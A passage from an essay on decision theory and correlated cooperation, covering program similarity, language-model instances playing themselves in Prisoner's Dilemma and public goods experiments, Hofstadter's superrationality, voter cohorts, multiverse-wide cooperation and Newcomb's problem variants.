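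This approach handles the programs in the table much better. A forecaster that learns A's output can work out at once what the bit-flipper will produce, so the flipper counts as fully related. The forecaster learns nothing new about the program that always writes 1011, because it could already predict that output from the code.

But the measure depends heavily on the forecaster. One powerful enough to run Y itself has nothing left to learn about Y, so it would find no relation even between exact copies. The measure can also be misleading, much as the smoking lesion misleads an EDT agent. For example, two otherwise unrelated programs might both cooperate if a certain enormous number is prime. Learning what one does would help the forecaster predict the other, but neither program's way of deciding affects whether the number is prime. TsviBT had other uses in mind, such as finding the parts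 of two world-models that serve the same function, and doubted that the idea worked as stated even for those.

People who work with language models often compare answers instead. Kundu and colleagues had five models answer 150 questions from each of four tests and computed how often each pair agreed. Agreement was high on moral dilemmas and personality questions, and much lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The researchers then showed the models these agreement scores and had them play a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player 1 point for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. The models averaged 1.73 points when shown the scores from moral dilemmas and 1.02 when shown those from the exam, so whether the same models cooperated depended on which test the researchers used to measure agreement.

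Perhaps no single number is correct. In early discussions of UDT, people on LessWrong noticed that a designer has a lot of freedom in choosing when to represent two computations by one variable. Some defenders of FDT are content with this, and regard logical counterfactuals as subjective, as Bayesians regard prior probabilities. The designer would then partly determine how much correlation an agent sees.

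Exact copies designed to treat each other as one computation both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, while copies designed to treat each other as independent both defect and get $1,000 each. Their moves match either way, so nobody could tell from their play that either designer had made a mistake. Designers have less freedom with other opponents, because an agent that thinks its decision is linked to that of an opponent who defects regardless will cooperate and get nothing.

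### Copies that need to act differently

Copies have an advantage when they need to do the same thing. Suppose two copies are in separate rooms, each with two buttons. If both press button 1, they win $100 each. If both press button 2, they win $200 each. Otherwise they win nothing. In standard game theory, both pressing button 1 is an equilibrium because neither player gains by switching alone, but copies who know they are copies press button 2.

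Wei Dai found a game in which this kind of reasoning fails. Somebody copies an agent and tells one copy that she is number 1 and the other that she is number 2. Each chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each wins $10 if their choices differ, and otherwise they win nothing.

UDT in its original form picks the best output for the input at hand. Copy 1 considers what would follow if her program output A or B on being told "1". If she assumes that the other copy will do as she does, she expects to lose with either letter. If she breaks the tie by choosing the letter that comes first in the alphabet, the other copy does the same, and both lose. Defenders of the original theory pointed out that it gets the right answer if copy 1 happens to believe that A wins and copy 2 happens to believe that B wins, but in that case whoever supplied those beliefs has already solved the problem.

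Dai's repair, known as UDT1.1, has the agent choose a policy before she considers her number. Her program could follow four policies here: always A, always B, A for number 1 and B for number 2, or the reverse. The last two win. Because the agents are copies, they go through the list in the same order and settle on the same winning policy without any discussion. Each then looks up her own number to see which action the policy gives her.

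If nobody gives them different numbers, two deterministic copies with the same input must make the same choice and lose every time. The best they can do is toss separate coins. If each chooses A with probability *q*, they differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most one half, so each wins at most $5 on average. Kundu and colleagues show that, in their model, a strategy is stable among exact copies only if no other strategy would do better when everyone used it. Tossing a fair coin meets that condition here, even though the copies still lose half the time.

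### Language models playing themselves

Instances of one language model are the closest thing to such copies in practical use, but they are seldom exact copies. According to Kundu and colleagues, two agents built on language models would need the same underlying model, quantization (the precision to which the model's numbers are stored), surrounding software and prompt to be exact copies.

Even then, two instances with the same prompt can choose differently by chance. A language model turns a text into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one by a random draw. The instances therefore share a *probability* of cooperating. If it is 90%, they will make the same move 82% of the time, but because their draws are independent, when one defects the other still cooperates nine times in ten. If they share a probability *c*, each earns 1 + 3*c*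 − *c*² points on average with the standard payoffs. That rises steadily to 3 points at *c* = 1, so a model that chose as LDT advises would always cooperate. Models that write out their reasoning make hundreds of draws before they decide, so two instances can follow quite different arguments.

It is hard to tell a model unambiguously that its opponent is similar to it. When Kundu and colleagues first wrote that the model was a certain percentage similar to its opponent, the models interpreted this in at least three ways: as a vague likeness of style or values, as the chance that the two answers would be correlated, or as the chance that both answers came from the same probability distribution. These interpretations call for different decisions, and the researchers reworded the prompt until most models settled on one.

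The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models tend to defect in one-shot dilemmas when nobody mentions similarity, whether or not they reason first.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested what happens when a model is told that it is playing itself. They used a public goods game, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma with many levels of cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, every player receives 10 points and puts any number of them into a common pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally. With two players, a player gets back only 0.8 points for each point she contributes, so she earns more by keeping it. Yet both players earn 16 points a round if they contribute everything and only 10 if they contribute nothing.

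In their first two studies, the researchers had GPT-4o play Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick play Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told some models to put collective welfare first and others to maximise their own points, and gave the rest only the rules. They ran 100 games for each combination. The table shows how much a model's average contribution per round changed when it was told that it was playing itself, in games where both players had the same instruction.

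| Model | Collective, study 1 | Collective, study 2 | Selfish, study 1 | Selfish, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

The selfish models in study 1 behaved roughly in line with LDT. A player who wants only her own points and thinks her opponent will do whatever she does should contribute more. But the same belief made the collective-minded models contribute less, which the theory does not explain. Long and Teplica suggest those models may have grown wary of an opponent as capable as themselves.

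The effect also depended on the prompts. In study 1, they repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes seemed irritated when it commented on the repetition. For study 2, the researchers reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasoning. Most of the differences shrank to well under a point, and for Llama and Qwen3 with selfish prompts, they changed sign.

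No player in those studies actually faced a copy of itself. In a third study, four instances of the same model played one another with the same instruction, in 50 games per condition. The researchers again told the players who their opponents were in half the games and called the opponents other AI agents in the rest. With a collective-minded instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it was told that it faced itself, and Llama up to 1.5 more. With a selfish instruction, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama contributed less and gave up sooner. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Seven of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant. The players were near-copies in both conditions, so the differences came from what they had been told.

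Repeated play makes all of this hard to interpret, because a player who can see past contributions has ordinary reasons to reward or punish them. The same problem affects *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), which describes tournaments of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas among agents that shared one model and one prompt and could look up their past games. The opening round of a public goods game is easier to interpret, since there are no past contributions to respond to. In Long and Teplica's first study, every model except Llama already differed by two or three points in that round.

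A more direct test separates being the same model from reasoning the same way. Kundu and colleagues report that Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) told language models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion as they did. The models' cooperation followed that information, not whether the other player was the same model. An LDT agent should also consider whether the other player will reach the same conclusion, because two instances of one model with conflicting instructions may decide quite differently, while two models from rival companies may work through a problem the same way.

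## Strangers who reason alike: voters and distant civilisations

Two strangers don't share a program, and neither has a model of the other. If their decisions depend on one another, it must be because both work through the same considerations to the same conclusion. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that this is enough to make cooperation rational, and he tested the idea on his friends. He reported what they did in a magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985).

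### Twenty friends and a letter

Hofstadter wrote to twenty people and asked each for a single letter, C or D, as their move in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were the standard ones, in dollars, so each person would get $57 if everyone sent C and $19 if everyone sent D. He told them to aim only at their own winnings and to consult nobody, and he remarked that they were all about equally bright.

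Hofstadter's own answer starts from long division. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reason determines what to do in the game as arithmetic determines the quotient, all rational players will give the same answer, and each need only ask whether she prefers $57 or $19. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way, rely on one another to do so, rely on one another to rely on it, and so on. He thought the argument held even if the others' answers were already in sealed envelopes on the player's desk. Someone who corrects her quotient from 49 to 39 changes her belief about what is in the other envelopes without supposing that their contents have changed.

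He expected most of his friends to send C, but fourteen sent D and six sent C. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators got $15 each.

The defectors were the players who most clearly shared a line of reasoning. David Policansky, Sidney Nagel and Dorothy Denning all defected because they couldn't affect the others' moves, or because defecting pays more whatever the others do. They didn't take into account that other players were reasoning the same way. The cooperators' reasons varied more. Chris Morgan tossed a coin, Charles Brenner didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett would rather have been swindled into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than have sold it. Hofstadter complained that people had cooperated for the wrong reasons.

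Players who reason alike can gain by cooperating if there are enough of them. Suppose *k* players make the same choice and *m* of the other players cooperate. Each member of the group gets 3(*k* − 1 + *m*) dollars if the group cooperates and 19 + 4*m* dollars if it defects. With six cooperators outside the group, cooperating pays more once the group has ten members, who then get $45 each instead of $43. So if ten of the fourteen defectors were following the same argument, each of the ten would have earned $2 more if that argument had led them to cooperate.

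Smaller groups should defect. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* points out that making the same choice as four other players is not enough to justify cooperating. If the remaining fifteen players split eleven to four in favour of defecting, each of the five gets $24 by cooperating and $35 by defecting.

Hofstadter's second analogy, with election forecasting, supports much less than his first. After the first seven answers split five D to two C, he guessed that the final tally would be about fourteen to six. Television networks call elections from a few early districts in the same way, because the same mixture of pressures acts on voters everywhere. Arbital takes the success of his guess to suggest that an average early respondent was correlated with about two of the next thirteen. But a pollster's sample is evidence of a mixture that already existed. It gives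 no reason to think that anyone else would have voted differently if one person in the sample had.

Even a player who counts such evidence in full, as an EDT agent would, finds it too weak to justify cooperating. Suppose she thinks every share of cooperators from 0% to 100% is equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, observing one cooperator raises the chance that the next person cooperates from 1/2 to 2/3, and observing one defector lowers it to 1/3. If she treats her own move as the observation, cooperating is worth 2 points per opponent and defecting 2.33, so she should defect. Once she has seen the first seven replies, the chance that the next person cooperates is 40% if she cooperates and 30% if she defects, and defecting is worth one point more per opponent. Hofstadter's argument therefore depends on the long division case, where a different answer from one reasoner would mean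 a different answer from all of them, and not just on her being typical.

That kind of tie is fragile among people, as Hofstadter learned from a game invented by his friend Robert Wolf. Twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that one shouldn't push, but Wolf said he would push without a qualm. A player who treats the others as independent should push if she thinks each of them has more than about an 11% chance of pushing. A slight doubt about one person grows when she realises that the others must have the same doubt, and grows again when she realises that they have realised it too. Hofstadter called this reverberant doubt, and noted that clever players would succumb to it faster than slow ones. Superrational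 players are immune, because each knows that if she decides to push, the others will too, and they will all do worse than if nobody had pushed. But each has to be sure that the others are superrational, and the game gives her no way to be sure.

### A cohort of voters

An election involves far more people than Hofstadter's letter did, so even a small fraction of the electorate may include thousands who think alike. Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else* tells a voter to imagine everyone similar enough to her that they will probably make the same decision about voting, and then to ask whether the benefits of all of them voting outweigh the downsides.

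Suppose 10,000 people favour the same candidate and decide alike. Voting costs each of them $10 in time and trouble, and together they have a 0.5% chance of swinging the result. If one member's decision settles what the whole group does, she gets that 0.5% chance for her $10, so she should vote if the outcome she wants is worth more than $2,000 to her. If she counts only her own vote, her chance of swinging the result is about 10,000 times smaller, or one in two million, and the outcome would have to be worth more than $20 million to her.

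The contrast depends on her being selfish. Suppose the outcome is worth $2,000 to each member of the cohort and she cares about the others as much as herself. The outcome is then worth $20 million to her, and a one-in-two-million chance of it is worth $10, which covers her costs. A public-spirited CDT agent therefore votes at exactly the same point as the selfish LDT agent. Arbital makes CDT look worse by saying that, when an election is decided by three votes, no voter gets any credit for the result under CDT. That is right in hindsight, but a CDT agent decides before the count, when her vote still has a small chance of being decisive.

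The members of a real cohort don't all decide the same way. If each of the other 9,999 members has the same sensitivity to her decision, with voting in place of cooperating, then her decision to vote adds, on average, her own vote plus that fraction of the other 9,999 votes.

| Sensitivity of each other member | Votes that go with her decision | What the outcome must be worth to her |
|---|---|---|
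| 100% | 10,000 | $2,000 |
| 10% | about 1,000 | about $20,000 |
| 1% | about 100 | about $200,000 |
| 0.1% | about 11 | about $1.8 million |
| 0% | 1 | $20 million |

Weak ties to many people's decisions can thus matter more than perfect ties to a few. At a sensitivity of 1%, the outcome needs to be worth only a hundredth of what a lone voter would require, but that is still $200,000, a large stake in an election for most people.

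A further difficulty is that supporters of any party can think "people like me should turn out." If the other side's supporters reason about turnout as she does, her decision brings them out as well. Suppose there are 8,000 of them and the sensitivity is 10% on both sides. Her decision then goes with about 1,000 votes for her candidate and 800 against, a net gain of about 200, so the outcome must be worth about $100,000 to her for voting to be worthwhile. If the two sides are equally large and equally sensitive, the additional votes cancel out and she is left with little more than her own vote. Arbital avoids this by speaking of people who vote the same way for similar reasons. For the argument to work, something in those reasons must be specific to one side.

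### How people treat such ties

Some voters seem to reason this way. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which kind of voter determines the margin in an election. Under the first theory, but not the second, a student could regard her own vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too. Her vote had the same causal effect under both, yet more students said they would vote after reading the first theory.

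A companion experiment counts against reading this result as support for LDT. Quattrone and Tversky had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. Some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others that such people tolerate it worse. The students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told was associated with a long life. As in the smoking lesion problem, a student's reasoning could not affect how long her constitution would let her live, so an LDT agent would have taken her arm out when it hurt. People in both experiments responded to good news about themselves whether or not that news could have depended on their reasoning, so their intuitions are closer to EDT than to LDT.

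The best-known evidence from the Prisoner's Dilemma comes from Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, a later paper that models the results, participants played a series of one-shot games, each against a different opponent. In some games they were told that they had been randomly picked for a "bonus group" and could see the opponent's move before choosing. Many players defected when they knew the move, whether the opponent had cooperated or defected, but cooperated when they didn't know it. *Eristic reasoning*, another later paper, reports that 37% cooperated when the move was unknown.

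Xin, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in 72 students who each played 150 rounds (*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, 2026).

| What the student knew | How often students defected |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 80.1% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 69.9% |
| Nothing | 64.1% |

Psychologists treat this as a lapse because it violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under that principle, a player who would defect if she knew the other player's move, whichever move it was, should also defect without knowing it. But the principle assumes that his move doesn't depend on her decision, so an LDT agent could show the same pattern without any lapse. If neither player knows the other's move, both face the same problem and may reason the same way. If she has seen his move but he hasn't seen hers, she is reasoning from different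 information, and her decision may no longer be linked to his.

People may cooperate for a different reason. Shafir and Tversky's explanation is that people fail to think through each possibility in turn. The opponents in Xin and colleagues' experiment did not exist, so any student who cooperated because she thought her decision was linked to her opponent's was mistaken.

Economists have a harsher name for that thought. Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, built a model of players who act as if their own choice made the opponent more likely to choose the same. Each player has a private number α between 0 and 1, the probability she gives to the opponent's move matching hers whatever she does. Otherwise, she thinks, he decides independently, and she gives him some probability Γ of cooperating. At the standard payoffs, her model tells her to cooperate when

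$$\alpha > \frac{1+\Gamma}{3+\Gamma}.$$

This is the earlier threshold for cooperating, with α as the sensitivity, and it again lies between 1/3 and 1/2, depending on Γ.

Suppose values of α are spread evenly through a population from 0 to 1. When players' expectations match what players do, the 56% with an α above 0.44 cooperate. If players are paired at random and nobody's move actually depends on anybody else's, defectors average about 3.2 points and cooperators about 1.7, although a player with an α of 1 expected 3.

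Daley and Sadowski treat the belief as an error from the outset, though they acknowledge that serious philosophers have defended cooperation on evidential grounds. They also think the belief is about influencing moves that haven't been made yet. They cite the psychologist Ellen Langer's finding that people bet more on a coin about to be tossed than on one already tossed but still hidden. This suggests a way to tell magical thinkers from superrational ones. In his letter, Hofstadter asked his friends whether they would choose differently if everybody else had answered a week earlier. Anyone who says yes believes in something like influence, because a logical tie, like the quotient in the sealed envelope, is just as strong after a week.

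Expecting others to do the same is even more common, and proves even less. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a comparison of pure and mixed strategies, reports that participants in these experiments tend to guess that others will play as they themselves intend to. They may be right about what their opponents will do, but a player gains by cooperating only if her opponent would have acted differently had she defected. The same paper cites an experiment by Rachel Croson in which players asked to predict their partner's move before choosing their own cooperated about 30% less than players who weren't asked. Perhaps writing down a prediction makes players treat their partner's move as fixed, and defecting always gives a higher payoff against a fixed move.

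### When the belief is true

Jim Buhler, who studies this kind of cooperation, proposes three conditions that must hold for two strangers' decisions to be linked, which he calls "decision-entanglement". The two must have compatible decision theories. Their ways of forming beliefs must also be linked, so that they give similar results on similar inputs and neither player can change hers alone. Finally, the evidence they have seen must be compatible.

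Each condition rules out some pairs. A CDT agent defects in every one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, even if an EDT agent cooperates in the hope that he will too. Two EDT agents can also choose differently. If John thinks they are linked and Arif, having read different evidence or weighed it differently, thinks they aren't, John cooperates and Arif defects. Buhler counts two CDT agents as linked if they are copies, even though both defect and neither cares about the link. Two unrelated CDT agents also both defect, but he would call that a coincidence.

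Strangers can rarely be certain that all three conditions hold. In an appendix to his proposal, Buhler calculates how confident a player must be that she and the other are linked. He gets the same formula as Daley and Sadowski, with α now standing for her credence in a real dependence. The result is the same whether α is a delusion or a well-founded estimate, and whether she is half sure of a complete link or fully sure of a link that holds half the time.

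The formula depends on Γ, the chance that the other player cooperates if there is no link, and Buhler leaves open how to estimate it. Γ drops out for some payoffs. For example, if the reward for exploiting a cooperator is 4 points instead of 5, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 3, whatever the other does. She should then cooperate if α is above 1/3, the ratio of her loss to the other's gain.

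A commenter on Buhler's post objected that two of the three conditions are superfluous, because it makes no difference how the agents came by their beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob use quite different methods and evidence but happen to reach the same beliefs, including the belief that they share all their beliefs and use the same decision procedure. If that procedure is EDT or FDT, both will cooperate, and they will be right to.

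Buhler answered with an example in which Bob cooperates unconditionally. Alice may believe that her decision is linked to his, and given that belief she should cooperate. But the belief is false. Bob would have cooperated anyway, so she gets 2 points fewer than if she had defected. Buhler wrote that two agents' decisions do not become dependent just because both agents believe they are.

The commenter and Buhler are both right, about different cases. In the commenter's example, Alice and Bob do apply the same procedure to the same beliefs, so their belief that they are linked is true. That belief is false in Buhler's example, which therefore doesn't refute the commenter. How Alice and Bob came to the belief matters if Alice can reconsider it. Suppose she stops believing that they are linked and defects. If Bob reached the belief in a different way, nothing makes him drop it at the same time,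 and she exploits him. The commenter had allowed for this, saying that Alice must not be able to talk herself out of her beliefs without making Bob more likely to do the same. He regarded that as a fact about how the two decide, while Buhler regarded it as a fact about how they form beliefs. Either way, two people who agree today may not be linked if they would change their minds for different reasons.

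### Civilisations that never meet

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) extends the idea to civilisations far beyond the reach of any signal. Modern physics suggests that the universe may be vast, or one of many. If so, such civilisations probably exist, and some of their members may reason about decisions much as some humans do. They may also want different things, and some may care, as some humans do, about what happens everywhere. Oesterheld argues that if a human gives some weight to these beings' values when deciding what to do here, she makes it more likely that they give some weight to hers. If both do so, each gets a little of what it wants in places it can never reach.

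The partners must agree on whether to take distant strangers' values into account, but they need not play the same game or take the same physical action. Oesterheld argues that to get the most from such a bargain, all the participants should pursue one compromise goal, a weighted sum of what each of them values. Since humans know so little about alien values, his practical advice is fairly modest. It includes promoting ordinary cooperation, moral reflection and a plurality of values, and making sure that wiser descendants take up the project.

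As in voting, the argument seems stronger when many others are involved. Suppose that a civilisation gives up 1 unit of what it values to promote other values, and that a million civilisations with other values are each only 0.1 percentage points more likely to cooperate if it does. Each one that cooperates does 0.01 units of good by the first civilisation's standards. On average, a thousand more cooperate, so the first civilisation gains 10 units for the 1 it gives up.

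But there may also be distant civilisations that share its values, and their decisions are linked to its own as well. If there are 10,000 of these, each with a sensitivity of 1%, another hundred of them give up a unit each, so 101 units are given up in total for a return of 10. These civilisations play the same role as the opposing party's voters in an election. A larger universe multiplies both the losses and the gains, so size alone cannot make cooperation worthwhile. That depends on how much good each participant can do for the others with a given sacrifice, and on whether those with different values are nearly as closely tied to one's decision as those with the same values. One might expect them to be less closely tied, since people who want the same things often think alike in other ways too.

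Buhler's conditions are hard for distant civilisations to meet. They must follow a decision theory that takes such links seriously, have concluded that the universe is large and inhabited, and have thought of this kind of bargain and judged it sound. If a civilisation has never considered the question, its decision does not depend on ours in the way the bargain requires. Hofstadter could count the replies to his letters, and hardly any of his twenty clever correspondents, who had broadly similar educations, found the superrational argument unaided. We will never be able to collect the same evidence about aliens. It is reasonable to reply that older civilisations have had longer to think, and that the argument needs only some of them to agree, but neither point provides an estimate of the sensitivity.

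Two participants might also estimate it differently. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2023) treats the matter as a bargaining problem among parties unsure of one another's values and circumstances. He confirms that unless they all maximise the same weighted sum, some other arrangement would be better for everyone, and then asks how they could settle on the same weights without talking. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have had without a deal. Separate reasoners could naturally converge on it, as two people who lose each other in a city might both head for the main station.

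Treutlein models the correlations using the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's notion of a dependency equilibrium. A single probability distribution covers what all the players do together, and each player picks the act that is best given what that act indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be such an equilibrium. But the players all use the same distribution, so they cannot disagree about how closely their choices are correlated. In Daley and Sadowski's model they can, because each player has her own α and the players agree only on how α is distributed across the population. As a result, some of them are wrong about their opponents.

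Disagreement about sensitivity can be evidence that it is lower than one side thinks. Suppose two civilisations could compare their estimates of the sensitivity between them, and from the same considerations one had arrived at 60% and the other at 20%. With a threshold of 1/3, the first would cooperate and the second would defect. The first would then have good reason to lower its estimate, because the two had given different answers to the question that determines whether they cooperate. Civilisations that can never compare estimates have to guess how often this would happen.

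## A predictor and the agent it predicts

Strangers' decisions are linked only if the strangers happen to reason alike. A predictor's decision can be linked to an agent's even if he is quite unlike her, as long as he has studied her well enough to forecast what she will do.

Newcomb's problem is the standard example. In the version that Omicron's offer parodied, the agent may take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. Before she chooses, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only if he predicts that she will take it alone. The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed the problem in print in 1969, and Neal (2026) reports in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that 57 years of debate have led to no consensus.

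### How good the predictor must be

Suppose the forecast is right with probability *r*, whichever choice she makes. If she takes one box, she gets $1,000,000 with probability *r*. If she takes both, she gets $1,000 for certain and another $1,000,000 if the predictor was wrong. Taking one box pays more on average when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,r > 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-r)$$

which holds when *r* is above 0.5005, or 50.05%. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version the predictor is right 99% of the time, so one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000. A CDT agent rejects this comparison because the closed box is already full or empty, and either way she gets $1,000 more by taking both.

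A predictor slightly better than a coin toss is enough because the agent gives up only $1,000 for a better chance at $1,000,000, so she needs a sensitivity of only 0.1%. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, she gains 3 or 4 points if the other player cooperates and loses 1 or 2 by cooperating herself, which is why the match rate there had to exceed 71%. Newcomb's problem would require an equally good predictor if the open box contained about $430,000.

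A predictor can be accurate overall even if his forecasts don't depend on what people choose. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always forecasts "both" is right 99% of the time, but his sensitivity is 0. Neal therefore requires the predictor to be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both.

It also matters how the predictor achieves his accuracy. Neal argues that a modestly accurate predictor is feasible today, although philosophers have often dismissed Newcomb's problem as science fiction. The predictor could examine people, look up facts such as their age, birthplace and grades, and use statistical patterns in who takes one box. Neal thinks people facing such a predictor should clearly take both boxes, but an EDT agent would take only one if the predictor's accuracy exceeded 50.05%.

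An LDT agent has some reason to side with Neal. If the predictor goes by her grades, his forecast doesn't model her reasoning, just as the lesion in the smoking problem didn't. But he must have learned from earlier participants what people with her grades tend to do. If some of them reasoned as she does, the pattern he found depends on which choice that reasoning leads to, and she is in much the same position as a voter with a like-minded cohort. Since a sensitivity of 0.1% is enough, a few such participants might make taking one box the better choice.

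Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a near-perfect predictor of a person would need a simulation so detailed that it was another copy of that person. He calls such prediction "you-complete". Neal agrees that the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, as functionalists about the mind believe, the participant cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the real box to be filled or left empty. So even a CDT agent should take one box if she cares what the original wins and thinks the chance that she is the simulation is more than about one in a thousand.

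Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer with both crude and near-perfect predictors. An LDT agent also takes one box when the predictor simulates her, but she doesn't need to consider whether she is the simulation. She would do the same if the predictor had worked out her decision on paper without simulating anybody. Predicting a human this way may be impossible, but one can sometimes prove what a program will output without running it.

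### Lewis's equivalence

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma between two similar people is a Newcomb problem for each of them. In the twin dilemma with dollar payoffs, an agent gets $1,000,000 if her twin cooperated, and defecting gets her an extra $1,000 either way. If we replace "her twin cooperated" with "the predictor forecast one box", her payoffs are the same in all four cases.

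Lewis argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins is a Newcomb problem, even though neither twin makes a forecast. On his view, Newcomb's problem requires only a process that reliably matches the agent's choice without being caused by it, and a similar person deciding the same question meets that requirement. Lewis, a causal decision theorist, concluded that one should take both boxes and defect. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the equivalence but conclude that one should take one box and cooperate. In their account, the predictor's mind contains a kind of twin of the agent.

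The payoffs match exactly only if defecting gains the same amount against either move. With the standard points, it gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. More importantly, Newcomb's predictor has no stake in the outcome. He fills the box whenever he forecasts one-boxing because the problem defines him that way. An opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma might forecast the agent's cooperation perfectly and still defect to get his 5 points, in which case his sensitivity would be 0. To be a negotiating partner, he must both model her accurately and match his own move to the forecast.

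Neal rejects the analogy. He invented a simpler, impersonal version of Newcomb's problem to make causal intuitions easier to apply. He thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma and voting resemble this version, and that players should defect. His view is plausible for most pairs of strangers but less plausible for Lewis's similar prisoners, since few predictors could have a more personal model of an agent than her own twin.

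### When the model makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's model of the agent to be a mental picture, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. Errors in the model weaken the dependence between the prediction and the agent's decision but don't remove it, just as a calculator that sometimes fails still tends to give the right answer. So an FDT agent facing a 99% accurate predictor imagines that the closed box is 99% likely to be full if it takes only that box, and 99% likely to be empty if it takes both.

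This treats all of the predictor's accuracy as dependence, which is reasonable if his errors are random slips. But suppose he reads 98% of people perfectly and tosses a coin for the 2% he can't read. He is right 99% of the time. An agent who knows that he can't read her should take both boxes, because his forecast about her is random. Neal excludes such cases by requiring that nothing a participant knows about herself change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. Real predictors would often fail this condition, since people usually know things about themselves that a predictor doesn't.

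When one-boxers point to their winnings, causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. One can design a problem to reward any rule, even "choose the act that comes first in the alphabet". Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a problem is unfair only if it rewards agents for how they decide. Newcomb's predictor acts only on which decision he expects, however the agent reaches it, so an agent with any decision theory can get rich by predictably taking one box.

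### An agent who can compute the forecast

In a variant by Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box only if he forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full. CDT and EDT agents who see two full boxes take both, since they can already see the million. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000, because she chooses a policy for what to do on seeing two full boxes, and the forecast depends on that policy. By the same reasoning, a hitchhiker should pay a driver who rescued her because he expected her to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that agents who would take both boxes almost never see a full second box. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the contents before choosing.

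An FDT agent's decision and the forecast of it remain dependent even when she *sees* the forecast. Cases where she *calculates* the forecast instead are a problem for the theories, although one might expect the dependence to survive there too.

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) recasts Newcomb's problem as one in which an observer can predict an agent's decision better than the agent can. Drescher gave the advantage to the agent in a problem called "agent simulates predictor". The boxes are opaque again. The agent is a program that runs UDT and has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but he knows which decision theory it uses and how much computing power it has.

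1. The agent simulates the predictor in full and learns what he forecast.
2. The forecast now has a probability of 1 in the agent's calculations, and it stays at 1 whichever act the agent considers.
3. With the forecast fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can't carry out the agent's simulation, but he can follow steps 1 to 3, so he forecasts that the agent will take both and leaves the closed box empty.
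5. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and it leaves with $1,000.

An agent too weak to run the simulation might have taken one box and won $1,000,000.

Choosing a policy doesn't help here, because UDT ignores only its observations. Dai's algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory* must still work out what would follow from each possible output. He left this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which he treated as a black box. If the subroutine runs the predictor, the algorithm treats the result as an established fact.

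The difficulty goes back to Yudkowsky's example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that do the same multiplication. Someone who reads one display learns about the other only if she hasn't already worked out the answer herself. When a theory represents dependence as a correlation between uncertain answers, an agent that knows all the answers sees no dependence.

Dai found the same problem in a Prisoner's Dilemma played in turns. The second player has enough computing power to work out the first player's move in advance. Once it knows that move, no correlation is left, so it defects. The first player can foresee this and also defects. With the standard payoffs, they get 1 point each, though two equally limited players might have gotten 3 each.

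One participant in the later discussions objected that Drescher's predictor is no different from a rock, because its forecast does not depend on the agent's decision. If so, the agent is right to take both boxes. But the predictor forecasts by reasoning about what the agent's decision theory outputs, and it would have filled the box if it had seen that the theory would take only one. The forecast therefore depends on the decision as it does in the ordinary Newcomb problem, and the agent overlooks this because it has computed the answer.

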